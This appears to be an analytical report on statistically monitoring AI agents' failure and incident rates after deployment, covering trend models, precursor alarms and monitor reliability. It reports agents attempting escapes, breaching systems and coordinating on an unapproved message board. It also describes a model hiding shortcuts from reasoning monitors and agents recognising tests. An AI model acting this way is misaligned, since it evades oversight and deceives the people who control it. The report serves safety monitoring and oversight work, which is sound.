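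Other counts differ greatly in size and even in direction. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reports that the AI Incident Database, a public collection that draws heavily on news stories, added 148 incidents from May to July. The Observatory recorded 464 in June and July. The OECD's incident monitor covers the Observatory's whole July total in a single entry, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns*. The OECD also notes that AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news, which shows how the choice of denominator can reverse a trend. The falling share isn't evidence of greater safety, because the volume of AI news doesn't measure exposure.

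A count can also jump without a matching rise in the hazard when old incidents come to light. *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, 2026) describes how the known number of security incidents involving AI companies' agents went from "dozens" to tens of thousands within days in September, after a report by Axios.

### Estimating a trend in the failure rate

A company that logs its own agents' failures can avoid many of these problems by dividing each month's count by that month's exposure.

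With many months of data, statisticians usually fit a Poisson regression, a model for counts of events. Its basic form is

expected failures in month t = exposure in month t × exp(a + b × t).

Taking logarithms gives

log(expected failures) = log(exposure) + a + b × t.

The coefficient of the offset, log(exposure), is fixed at 1, so doubling use doubles the expected number of failures if the hazard stays the same. The coefficient b measures any remaining trend. The failure rate changes by a factor of exp(b) each month, so if b is 0.05, the rate rises by about 5% a month and 82% a year. Reliability-growth models also describe changing rates, but this model requires no assumption about repair and can fit a rise as easily as a fall.

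The estimate of b needs a margin of error, and the simplest one relies on failures being independent. Counts of independent failures at a steady rate follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. If a company expects 10 failures a month, the monthly count should usually be within about 3 of 10, since the standard deviation is √10, or about 3.2.

Real counts often vary more than they would if failures were independent, which is called overdispersion. Analysts measure it with a figure called φ. For each month, they square the difference between the actual and expected counts and divide by the expected count. They then add up the results and divide the total by the number of months minus the number of fitted parameters. If failures are independent, φ should be close to 1.

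Suppose a company has 4, 15, 8, 17, 6 and 10 failures in six months of equal use. The average is 10, and the squared differences from it add up to 130. Dividing by the average gives 13. There are six months and one fitted parameter, the average, so φ is 13/(6 − 1), or 2.6. The usual correction multiplies every margin of error by √φ, which makes each one about 1.6 times as wide here.

AI agents are likely to produce overdispersed counts, because copies of a model tend to fail together. A faulty tool update might cause fifty failures in a day and then none for weeks. In the Observatory's data, one widely read post could prompt others to share similar stories. The test results published by Shaffer Shane and colleagues imply that daily incident counts in the first and last periods varied about 1.6 times as much as independent events would. Allowing for this extra variation, the 95% interval for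 the 4.9-fold rise is about 3.5-fold to 6.9-fold. Chance therefore cannot explain the growth in the count, though changes in use and reporting still could.

### Self-driving cars in California

Pan and colleagues fitted this kind of model to the same Californian records in which Zoox's cars left autonomous mode seven times as often per mile as Waymo's. California collected both these events, called disengagements, and the miles driven, so the exposure is known. The model has a separate starting rate and monthly trend for each company, from December 2017 to November 2019.

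The last two columns of the table give the number of standard errors between each estimated trend and no change. A value above about 2 is the usual sign of a real trend.

| Company | Disengagements | Monthly change in rate per mile | φ | Standard errors from no change, uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | -2.1% | 2.03 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| Cruise | 154 | -7.0% | 1.09 | 6.3 | 6.0 |
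| Pony AI | 43 | -13.6% | 2.99 | 6.0 | 3.5 |
| Zoox | 58 | +0.8% | 1.12 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Cruise and Pony AI clearly improved. Cruise's decline of 7% a month amounts to 58% a year. Pony AI's monthly counts were the most erratic, but its rate fell so fast that the trend is still clear after the correction.

Waymo's cars seemed to be getting slightly better. Without the correction, the improvement is borderline and would pass a one-sided test at the 5% level. The correction widens the margin of error by 42%, which puts the improvement well within what chance could produce. This does not show that Waymo's rate was constant, because the corrected 95% interval runs from a fall of 5% a month to a rise of 1%, or from a 47% fall to a 13% rise over a year. Pan and colleagues conclude that the honest course would be to keep monitoring and not report progress.

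The correction does not explain why the counts were erratic. Some months may have had harder routes or a different mix of cars, and a model that included these factors would be better than one that only widens the margins of error. Disengagements are also an imperfect measure of danger, because a hazard that the car handles badly is counted only if someone takes over. If safety drivers came to trust their cars and took over less often, the rate would fall even if the cars drove no better.

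Companies could run the same analysis on AI agents if they logged each failure with the agent's version, memory settings and tools, and recorded total tool calls or hours of work. Pan and colleagues found no such records for agents in the public field data they reviewed. They think a registry of agent incidents helps engineers find similar cases but cannot provide a failure rate.

### Age, date and version

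Even a reliable rise in failures per task across the industry may not mean that any one system has become more dangerous. Suppose chatbots cause one incident per million tasks and agents cause ten. If agents' share of all tasks grows from 10% to 50%, the average rises 2.9-fold, from 1.9 to 5.5 incidents per million, though neither product has changed. The Observatory's data cover different sets of products in the first and last months, so they show very little about what happens to a single agent as it ages.

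Separate records for each version solve the problem of the changing mix, but they don't by themselves show why failures rise. The cause might be the agent's age, for example because its memory fills with bad habits; the calendar date, because attackers learn new methods or users set harder tasks; or the version, because each release is more capable than the last. An agent's age is always today's date minus its launch date, so any two of these determine the third.

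The table shows made-up failure rates per 10,000 tasks for three versions of an agent.

| Version | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, launched in the first quarter | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| B, launched in the second quarter | | 2 | 4 |
| C, launched in the third quarter | | | 4 |

One explanation is that the world is becoming more dangerous for all versions, so their rates double every quarter regardless of age or version. Another is that each version's rate doubles with every quarter of age and each new version starts at twice the launch rate of the one before, while the date has no effect. Both explanations fit the table exactly, and both predict a rate of 8 for all three versions in the next quarter. More data of the same kind could never distinguish between them.

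Demographers have the same problem separating the effects of age, period and year of birth. Sudden changes are easier to interpret than smooth trends. If all versions get worse in the same week, the cause is probably something outside them. Age is the more likely cause if each version gets worse about four months after its own launch.

Separating the causes of a smooth trend requires outside knowledge or an experiment. A company could run the saved copy described earlier on a random share of its current work, clearing its memory after every task. Any change in the copy's failure rate must then come from the tasks or the surroundings. Subtracting that change from the trend in the other agents leaves the effect of their age. In the example above, if the saved copy of version A stayed at 1 failure per 10,000 tasks while the ordinary copies went from 1 to 4, the first explanation would be wrong.

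The explanations also call for different remedies. If the cause is the agent's age, clearing its memory should help. If attackers have improved, every version needs better defences, and if new releases are more dangerous, the developer might have to go back to an older one.

### How many failures it takes to detect a rise

Suppose a company compares two periods in which it used an agent the same amount. If the hazard was the same in both, each failure was equally likely to happen in either period. If the hazard doubled, about two thirds of the failures should fall in the second period, and if it tripled, about three quarters.

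A common standard for such tests allows a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed and a 20% chance of missing a real rise. The total number of failures needed, over both periods, is then approximately

n = ((1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(p × (1 - p))) / (p - 0.5))²,

where p is the share of failures expected in the second period. The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on a normal curve that leave 5% and 20% in the tail. For a doubling, p is 2/3 and n is about 54. The company would conclude that the hazard had risen if at least 34 of the 54 failures came in the second period.

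The last column of the table assumes that failures are independent and that their rate starts at one per 10,000 agent-days, the upper limit in the earlier example of a hundred agents.

| Rise in hazard | Share of failures in second period | Failures needed, if independent | Failures needed, if φ is 2 | Agent-days needed in each period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 60% | 153 | 305 | 610,000 |
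| 2-fold | 67% | 54 | 107 | 180,000 |
| 3-fold | 75% | 23 | 45 | 58,000 |

To detect a doubling, a company with 100 agents would need each period to last almost five years, while a company with 10,000 agents would need each to last 18 days. Large developers can therefore detect fairly small changes in common failures, but most of their customers cannot.

A 5% limit on false alarms makes sense for a scientific journal, but a company may prefer a few unnecessary investigations to a missed doubling. If it accepts false alarms in 20% of comparisons, it needs only about 24 failures to detect a doubling. A developer could also be required to show that the hazard has not doubled. To rule out a doubling at the 5% level, with an 80% chance of succeeding if the hazard was really constant, it would need about 52 failures. Showing that the hazard has stayed roughly the same therefore takes nearly as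 much evidence as showing, at the same level, that it has doubled.

Comparing longer periods makes a steadily rising hazard easier to detect. A hazard that doubles every 90 days grows tenfold from one 300-day period to the next, and a total of about eight failures is enough to detect the increase. But the company would have to wait 600 days, unless it used a sequential alarm, which checks the record as it accumulates.

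The Observatory's first and last months contain 384 incidents, seven times as many as this test needs to detect a doubling. But the test works only if use and reporting stayed the same between the two periods or their changes were measured. If an estimate of use could be off by a factor of two, an apparent doubling of the hazard could be due to that error alone, and collecting more incidents would not correct it.

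### Failures that must not happen even once

A company that waited for 54 serious failures before it restricted an agent would expect about 18 in the first period and 36 in the second. That is 18 more than a constant hazard would have caused. Waiting that long to learn the trend may be acceptable if each failure is a mistaken refund, but not if each is a long outage at a hospital.

The test cannot work for an irreversible catastrophe, such as a permanent loss of human control, because it needs at least five failures and nobody will ever have a record of five such losses. Five is the minimum for significance at the 5% level even when every failure happens in the second period. If the hazard is constant, the chance of that happening is 6% with four failures and 1 in 32, or 3%, with five.

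A record without a catastrophe is just as uninformative about the trend, because two years without one are almost certain even if the hazard rises from 0.1% in the first year to 1% in the second.

Counts of milder failures can help show whether the hazard of a catastrophe is rising if both have the same causes. If the rate of an agent's attempts to get around its permissions doubles per tool call, with enough cases to rule out chance and no change in the work or the logging, that is a good reason to think the hazard of a serious breach has risen too. A fall in attempts is weaker evidence that the hazard has fallen, since training may remove clumsy attempts while leaving rarer, more skilful ones. The Observatory's scores can't be used to extrapolate from mild incidents to severe ones, because they rate the strength of the evidence that an incident was related to scheming, and only partly how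 serious it was.

Operators therefore have to make decisions about catastrophic failures before there is evidence that the hazard has risen. They should give an agent a new tool or a lasting memory only if they have a reason to believe that the hazard will stay low, such as a limit on the damage the agent could do with that tool.

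## What warning signs can show before a serious failure

An operator who cannot wait for serious failures can watch for precursors, lesser events that may signal a change in the hazard. An agent that tries to open a restricted database and gets an error message does no harm, but a rise in such attempts may mean that a breach has become more likely.

### Attempts and successes

In Bouke's model, the hazard of an escape is the chance of an attempt multiplied by the chance that it succeeds, so the hazard can grow while the number of breaches stays the same.

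Suppose that at launch an agent attempts a prohibited action in 0.1% of its tasks, and 5% of these attempts succeed. A year later it makes such attempts in 0.4% of its tasks, but better safeguards let only 1.25% of the attempts succeed.

| | At launch | A year later | If the safeguards then slip back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with an attempt | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Attempts that succeed | 5% | 1.25% | 5% |
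| Escapes per 100,000 tasks | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Blocked attempts per 100,000 tasks | 95 | 395 | 380 |

The escape rate has not changed after a year, although the agent is four times as likely to try. If somebody then misconfigures the safeguards, the hazard quadruples at once. A company that gives the agent 10,000 tasks a month would see an escape about every two months both at launch and a year later, but its blocked attempts would rise from about 10 a month to 40, an increase the company would easily notice.

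Few evaluations have measured both attempts and successes. In one that Bouke cites, by Yu, Carroll and Bentley, a model attempted prohibited actions in 82% of runs and carried them out in 41%. In another, a model made attempts in 23 of 25 runs (92%) and succeeded in three (12%). The tests were different, so these figures can't be used to rank the models. But success rates alone would make the second model look much better behaved, even though it tried about as often.

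The two chances also affect each other. An agent that meets a barrier may look for a way around it, so stricter safeguards can increase the number of attempts. An agent that gives up only after five failures will make five attempts at a task if a perfect barrier blocks it, but only one if nothing does. Counting tasks with at least one attempt avoids most of this problem.

### What the public record leaves out

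Bouke audited 22 public incident reports and 102 agent evaluations, dated from January 2025 to September 2026. Only one of the incidents happened in ordinary deployment. The others came from evaluations, internal tests or training, so they are weak evidence about how agents behave with customers.

In 20 of the 22 incidents, the agent had some effect outside its limits, and in 19, an environment that was supposed to be isolated had an open route to the outside. The reports do not include how many attempts preceded the successful one or how many of those a safeguard blocked, so readers cannot tell whether agents tried often against good barriers or rarely against poor ones. In nine of the reports, it is also unclear whether the agent could have finished its task without breaking the rules.

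The evaluations have similar gaps.

| What the evaluation recorded | Number out of 102 |
|---|---|
| Effects outside the limits, or violations of the task's rules | 87 |
| Safe stopping, as an outcome in its own right | 26 |
| Blocked attempts separately from successful ones, at least in part | 23 |
| Running out of attempts separately from failing, at least in part | 20 |

None of the evaluations included everything needed to estimate the full set of hazards from one attempt to the next. They also measured attempts in 17 different units, from tool calls to minutes, so their rates are not directly comparable.

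Some of these counts depend on judgement. A second reader of the incident reports agreed with the first only 55% of the time on whether the task had been possible. The questions also came from Bouke's model, so they favour the quantities it needs. But counts of blocked attempts are useful however the hazard is modelled, and a developer that already logs tool calls could publish them with little extra work.

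Another weakness of precursors is that they can take weeks to come to light, which leaves little warning. According to Bouke, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government statistics portal on 18 June 2026. OpenAI detected this 54 days later, on 11 August, and disclosed it on 24 September.

### Signs worth watching

Operators can track several signs of the changes that can make an agent more dangerous after launch. Each sign can also have an innocent explanation, which operators would need to rule out.

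| Sign | What it could show | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| More tasks with blocked attempts | The agent is more inclined to exceed its limits | Harder tasks, stricter rules or better logging also raise the count |
| Worse results on a fixed set of tests | The agent has changed, since the tests have not | An agent with memory may have learned the tests, which hides a decline |
| Wider permissions or new tools | Attempts can reach further and do more damage | Access does not show any inclination to misuse it |
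| Better ability to tell tests from real use | Good test results deserve less trust | The agent may behave the same way in both |
| More near misses | Only one or two safeguards stood between the agent and a serious failure | People report more of them after a well-known accident |
| Fewer safe stops | The agent persists when it should give up or ask for help | Its tasks may have become easier, so it has less reason to stop |

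Harder work can greatly increase the number of blocked attempts. During the evaluation in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their unapproved message board. Bouke calculates from these figures that an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as a solved one to be discussed there. Attempts to get around the rules may therefore rise sharply if a company starts giving an agent jobs it can't finish, even if the agent itself hasn't changed.

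The share of OpenAI's agents that used the message board also rose with reasoning effort, from about zero at the lowest levels to about 7% at the highest. A separate study of 840 runs found no unauthorised tool calls at either low or maximum effort, but its safeguards blocked all prohibited tools, so no violation could have succeeded. The agents still probed the rules more often at maximum effort, which a count of violations alone would have missed.

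Safe stops deserve more attention than they get, because when they become rarer, an escape can become more likely even if each attempt is no more dangerous. Suppose an agent cannot complete a task within its limits, and each attempt carries a 1% chance of escape and a 9% chance of a safe stop. With no limit on attempts, the chance that the run ends in an escape is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. If the chance of a safe stop falls to 1% per attempt, the run's chance of ending in an escape rises to 50%. In one benchmark with contradictory tasks, letting GPT-5 refer a task to a human cut its cheating from 54% to 9%.

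An agent may also try to stop but be unable to. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon an impossible task, but a misconfiguration kept the command from working, and it tried to give up seven more times. This was a warning about the test environment more than about the model.

Fixed tests are most useful when the operator runs them on a temporary copy of the agent and then deletes the copy, so the working agent never remembers the questions. They are less useful if the agent recognises them as tests. Suppose an agent recognises 80% of tests and passes all of those, but behaves in the other 20% as it does in real use. A failure rate of 0.1% across all tests would then mean a rate of 0.5% in real use. An operator can measure recognition by asking the agent to sort a mix of test and real records, though the agent could hide this ability by deliberately sorting them badly.

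Wider permissions are the easiest sign to observe because the operator usually grants them. The Missing Boundary, an experiment Bouke also summarises, varied whether an agent's restrictions had been weakened and whether it had an opportunity to do something unsafe. The agent exceeded its limits in 55% of runs when both were true, and in 9% or fewer in every other combination. When software that shortened the agent's history left out the restrictions, the figure was 87%. Operators should therefore review new permissions and check that an agent's limits survive each time it summarises its memory.

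Near misses can reveal a route to serious failure that nobody had considered. OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face hack describes one from 8 May, when an agent could not reach the material it needed and looked for another route. Its out-of-bounds attempt failed on the channel it was targeting, but it wrote data to another place that nobody had blocked. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar warning during a hacking test that it had accidentally made impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's test systems, which triggered a security alert but caused no damage. One near miss is weak evidence of a trend, but it is a good reason to close the route the model used.

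Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, borrow a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. They separate indicators, which are behaviours that would signal a loss of control in theory, from indications, which are documented cases. Their seven indicators include deception, self-preservation and unauthorised efforts to gain resources. Their scale runs from 0 (normal operation), through isolated and repeated incidents in real use, to 5 (a breakdown of control). It gives technical staff and executives a common language, but it has no measure of exposure, so a system could move from "isolated" to "widespread" incidents just because ten times as many people use it.

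### A weekly alarm

To decide whether precursors have really become more common, a company can use a sequential alarm, which updates a running score as each week's count arrives. Suppose an agent usually produces two precursors a week, and the company wants to know if the rate has doubled to four. The score starts at zero, and each week the company adds

(number of precursors × ln 2) - 2.

The alarm sounds when the score reaches ln 20, about 3.0. The formula compares how likely the week's count of precursors is at a rate of two a week and at a rate of four. Each precursor adds ln 2, about 0.69, because it is twice as likely at the higher rate. The formula also subtracts 2 each week, the difference between the two rates, because a quiet week is less likely at the higher rate.

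The total number of precursors needed to sound the alarm depends on how many weeks have passed.

| End of week | Expected total at the usual rate | Expected total at the doubled rate | Total that sounds the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 11 |
| 3 | 6 | 12 | 13 |
| 4 | 8 | 16 | 16 |
| 5 | 10 | 20 | 19 |

If the rate has doubled, the score rises by 0.77 a week on average and takes about four weeks to reach 3.0. The alarm has a 57% chance of sounding by the end of the fourth week. If the rate is still two, the score falls by 0.61 a week on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 3.0 is at most 5%.

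A gambling example explains the 5%. A gambler starts with $1 and each week bets everything they have, at fair odds, that the rate is four and not two. After any number of weeks, their fortune is e raised to the score. If the rate is two, fair bets make no money on average, so the chance that their fortune ever reaches $20 is at most one in 20. A company that instead ran an ordinary 5% test on each week's data alone would have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

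Tracking precursors can detect a change much sooner than waiting for serious failures. If one precursor in a hundred turns into a serious failure, this agent has about one serious failure a year. The test that needs 54 failures to detect a doubling would then have to compare two periods of about 17 years each. The precursor alarm takes about a month, but it shows only that precursors have increased. Serious failures may not have become more likely if the chance of a precursor turning into one has fallen.

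Several adjustments make the alarm more realistic:

- If use grows, the company should set the usual rate per task rather than per week. At two precursors per 10,000 tasks, it would subtract 3 in a week with 15,000 tasks.
- Eight blocked attempts from a single broken tool would sound the alarm in the first week, so it is better to count a burst with one cause as one event.
- A long quiet period pushes the score far below zero. After 26 weeks at the usual rate it would average about -16, and the alarm would then take around 25 weeks to notice a doubling.

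The usual remedy for the last problem is to reset the score to zero whenever it becomes negative. The alarm then responds quickly to a late rise, but false alarms will happen eventually. With a threshold of ln 20, they come at least 20 weeks apart on average. A threshold of ln 1,000 raises that to at least 1,000 weeks, but a doubling then takes about nine weeks to detect.

Pan and colleagues recommend responses that grow with the severity of the risk, from extra logging to pausing the agent, asking a human to confirm its actions, blocking them or isolating the system. The company could start extra logging when the score reaches ln 5, about two weeks after a doubling, and pause the agent at ln 20. With the ln 5 threshold, the chance of ever starting extra logging unnecessarily would be at most 20%.

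### Other monitors with guarantees

The weekly alarm assumes that the company knows the usual rate. If the true rate has been 2.5 a week all along, the limit on false alarms rises from 5% to about 30%. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) handles this kind of uncertainty by requiring the limit to hold for every process consistent with a model, which may allow a range of probabilities. The company could design the alarm for a usual rate of 2.5 a week. The 5% limit would then hold for any usual rate up to 2.5, but detecting a rise to four a week would take about eight weeks instead of four.

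*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) also uses the gambling argument, applying "testing by betting" to machine-learning systems whose inputs may change in unknown ways. Its method controls false alarms and, under some conditions, limits how long a violation can go unnoticed.

Checking whether a system's outputs are right can be expensive, so *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines a small number of true labels with many that a model generates. It builds on an earlier method that raises an alarm when a cautious low estimate of the average error rate since monitoring began exceeds a cautious high estimate of the original rate by more than a chosen margin. This average responds slowly to a late change. If the error rate is 2% for 40 weeks and then triples to 6%, the average takes about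 13 more weeks to pass 3%.

These monitors let a system continue until there is evidence that it has become worse. The opposite rule would restrict a system until there is evidence that it is safe enough. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (2026) points out that this second rule can trigger restrictions when the risk is acceptable, simply because the estimate is too uncertain. Such restrictions are a real drawback for an agent that sorts email, but they are probably worth accepting for one that could cause an irreversible catastrophe, because the first rule would let it keep running while its safety is uncertain.

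Banerjee and Raju (2026) also note in *CENTRY* that such monitors may detect that risk has passed a threshold without identifying the source. Their framework treats risk as changing throughout a system's life and divides it among data, hardware and models. They leave tools, human oversight and interactions between AI systems to possible extensions, although these are among the most likely sources of a rising hazard for an agent.

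### When more events go unseen

Every monitor depends on what it can detect:

observed events = actual events × chance of detection.

If attempts double while the chance of detecting each one halves, the number detected stays the same and no alarm sounds. A better monitor can cause a false alarm, because it detects more attempts even if the agent has not changed. The mathematical limit on false alarms does not prevent either problem.

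Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Google analysed a small training run, not part of any production model, in which the penalty for taking shortcuts also affected the model's written reasoning. Over the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

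Anyone monitoring the reasoning for such words would have seen an apparent large improvement while the behaviour was getting worse. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible during grading, these words stayed about as common, so the penalty probably caused the drop.

It is harder to tell how much detection suffered. A monitor that caught every shortcut the model mentioned would have caught 88.8% at the start and 63.6% at the end, a relative fall of 28%. If the wording fell by 61% while shortcuts increased by 26%, the amount of wording per shortcut fell by 69%. Detection could therefore have fallen much more for a monitor that relied on particular words than for one that assessed the reasoning as a whole.

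The example is a good reason not to train a model against the signs that operators use to monitor it. When a developer trains away a worrying pattern, that may correct the behaviour, remove the sign of it, or do a bit of both. Keeping some monitors entirely separate from training makes it easier to tell which has happened. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* explains other reasons why detection may become harder as models advance.

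Operators can estimate the chance of detection by planting known cases. Suppose a monitor flags 48 real attempts in both March and June. Testers also insert 100 artificial attempts into the logs each month, and the monitor flags 80 of these in March but only 60 in June. The best estimate of the real number is then 60 attempts in March (48/0.8) and 80 in June (48/0.6), an increase of a third even though the monitor flagged the same number of real attempts in both months.

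AISI similarly tested a monitor for cheating against examples that people had found by hand. It still treats its counts as minimum figures because the monitor may miss some cases. Planted cases have the same limitation because they resemble failures that someone has already imagined, and an agent that has learned to hide its actions may produce quite different ones.

### When old evidence expires

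If warning signs can fail, an operator also needs a rule for when to stop relying on an old safety record, even when no alarm has sounded. Pan and colleagues propose a strict rule that engineers should document every change to a prompt, policy, model, tool, skill or workflow and retest whatever it affects. They treat a system's updates to itself as repairs, for which they also want independent tests and human confirmation of any change with serious consequences.

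Such a rule could require a great deal of testing for an agent that changes often. Showing at 95% confidence that a version fails in no more than one in 1,000 cases takes about 3,000 tests without a failure. An agent that keeps ten changes a day would need 30,000 tests a day. It might be possible to automate that many tests, but people could not review each change carefully. A reasonable compromise would be to give small additions to memory a quick automated check, and to save full retests and human approval for new tools, permissions and weights. The accumulated changes would still need a separate test, because many small ones can add up.

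US rules for medical AI avoid some of this work by letting the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve changes in advance. A manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" along with its device, describing the intended changes, how it will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. For example, the maker of a system that reads X-rays might retrain it on images from more hospitals, provided it passes the agreed tests. Teaching it to diagnose a new disease would normally fall outside such a plan.

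The EU's AI Act similarly requires a new compliance assessment when a system it classes as high-risk is substantially modified. But if the system keeps learning after launch, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial.

Both sets of rules suit a system that learns within known bounds. They fit a self-evolving agent less well, because nobody can list in advance the tools it will write or the lessons it will store. A plan for such an agent could instead limit what it may change and set tests that every version must pass. For example, the agent could be allowed to improve its notes on processing refunds but not to raise its own spending limit.

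AI developers' own frameworks tend to concentrate on major changes. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers new frontier models and significant changes in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, if those changes mean the earlier assessment no longer reasonably applies. This is more flexible than retesting every update, but the developer has to judge which changes are significant. A customer might also make an agent much more dangerous without the developer knowing, by giving it a lasting memory or access to a payment system.

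In its risk reports of April and August 2026, Anthropic reassessed its models after a few months. Regular reviews are a useful addition to rules triggered by changes to the agent, because the hazard can rise when attackers learn new methods or users check less, even if the agent stays the same.

Evidence can also lose value gradually as a system is updated. Suppose an operator is 90% confident that each monthly update leaves an agent no more dangerous than before. If the updates are independent, the chance that none of the last 12 made it more dangerous is 0.9^12, or 28%, so a year-old record is a poor guide to how dangerous the agent is now. If the operator is 99% confident in each update, the chance is 89%.

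An operator could therefore run a full retest before this chance falls below 80%. At 90% confidence per update, that means a retest after every two updates, and at 99%, after every 22. Good tests of each update would raise the confidence and make full retests less frequent. The operator should choose a higher limit than 80% for an agent that could do great damage.

An agent can keep doing some work after the evidence about it has gone out of date. Pan and colleagues suggest limiting agents in early use to tasks that a human confirms, and withholding irreversible actions until field use has shown that the controls work. The same restrictions would suit an older agent that has changed too much for its past record to be good evidence.
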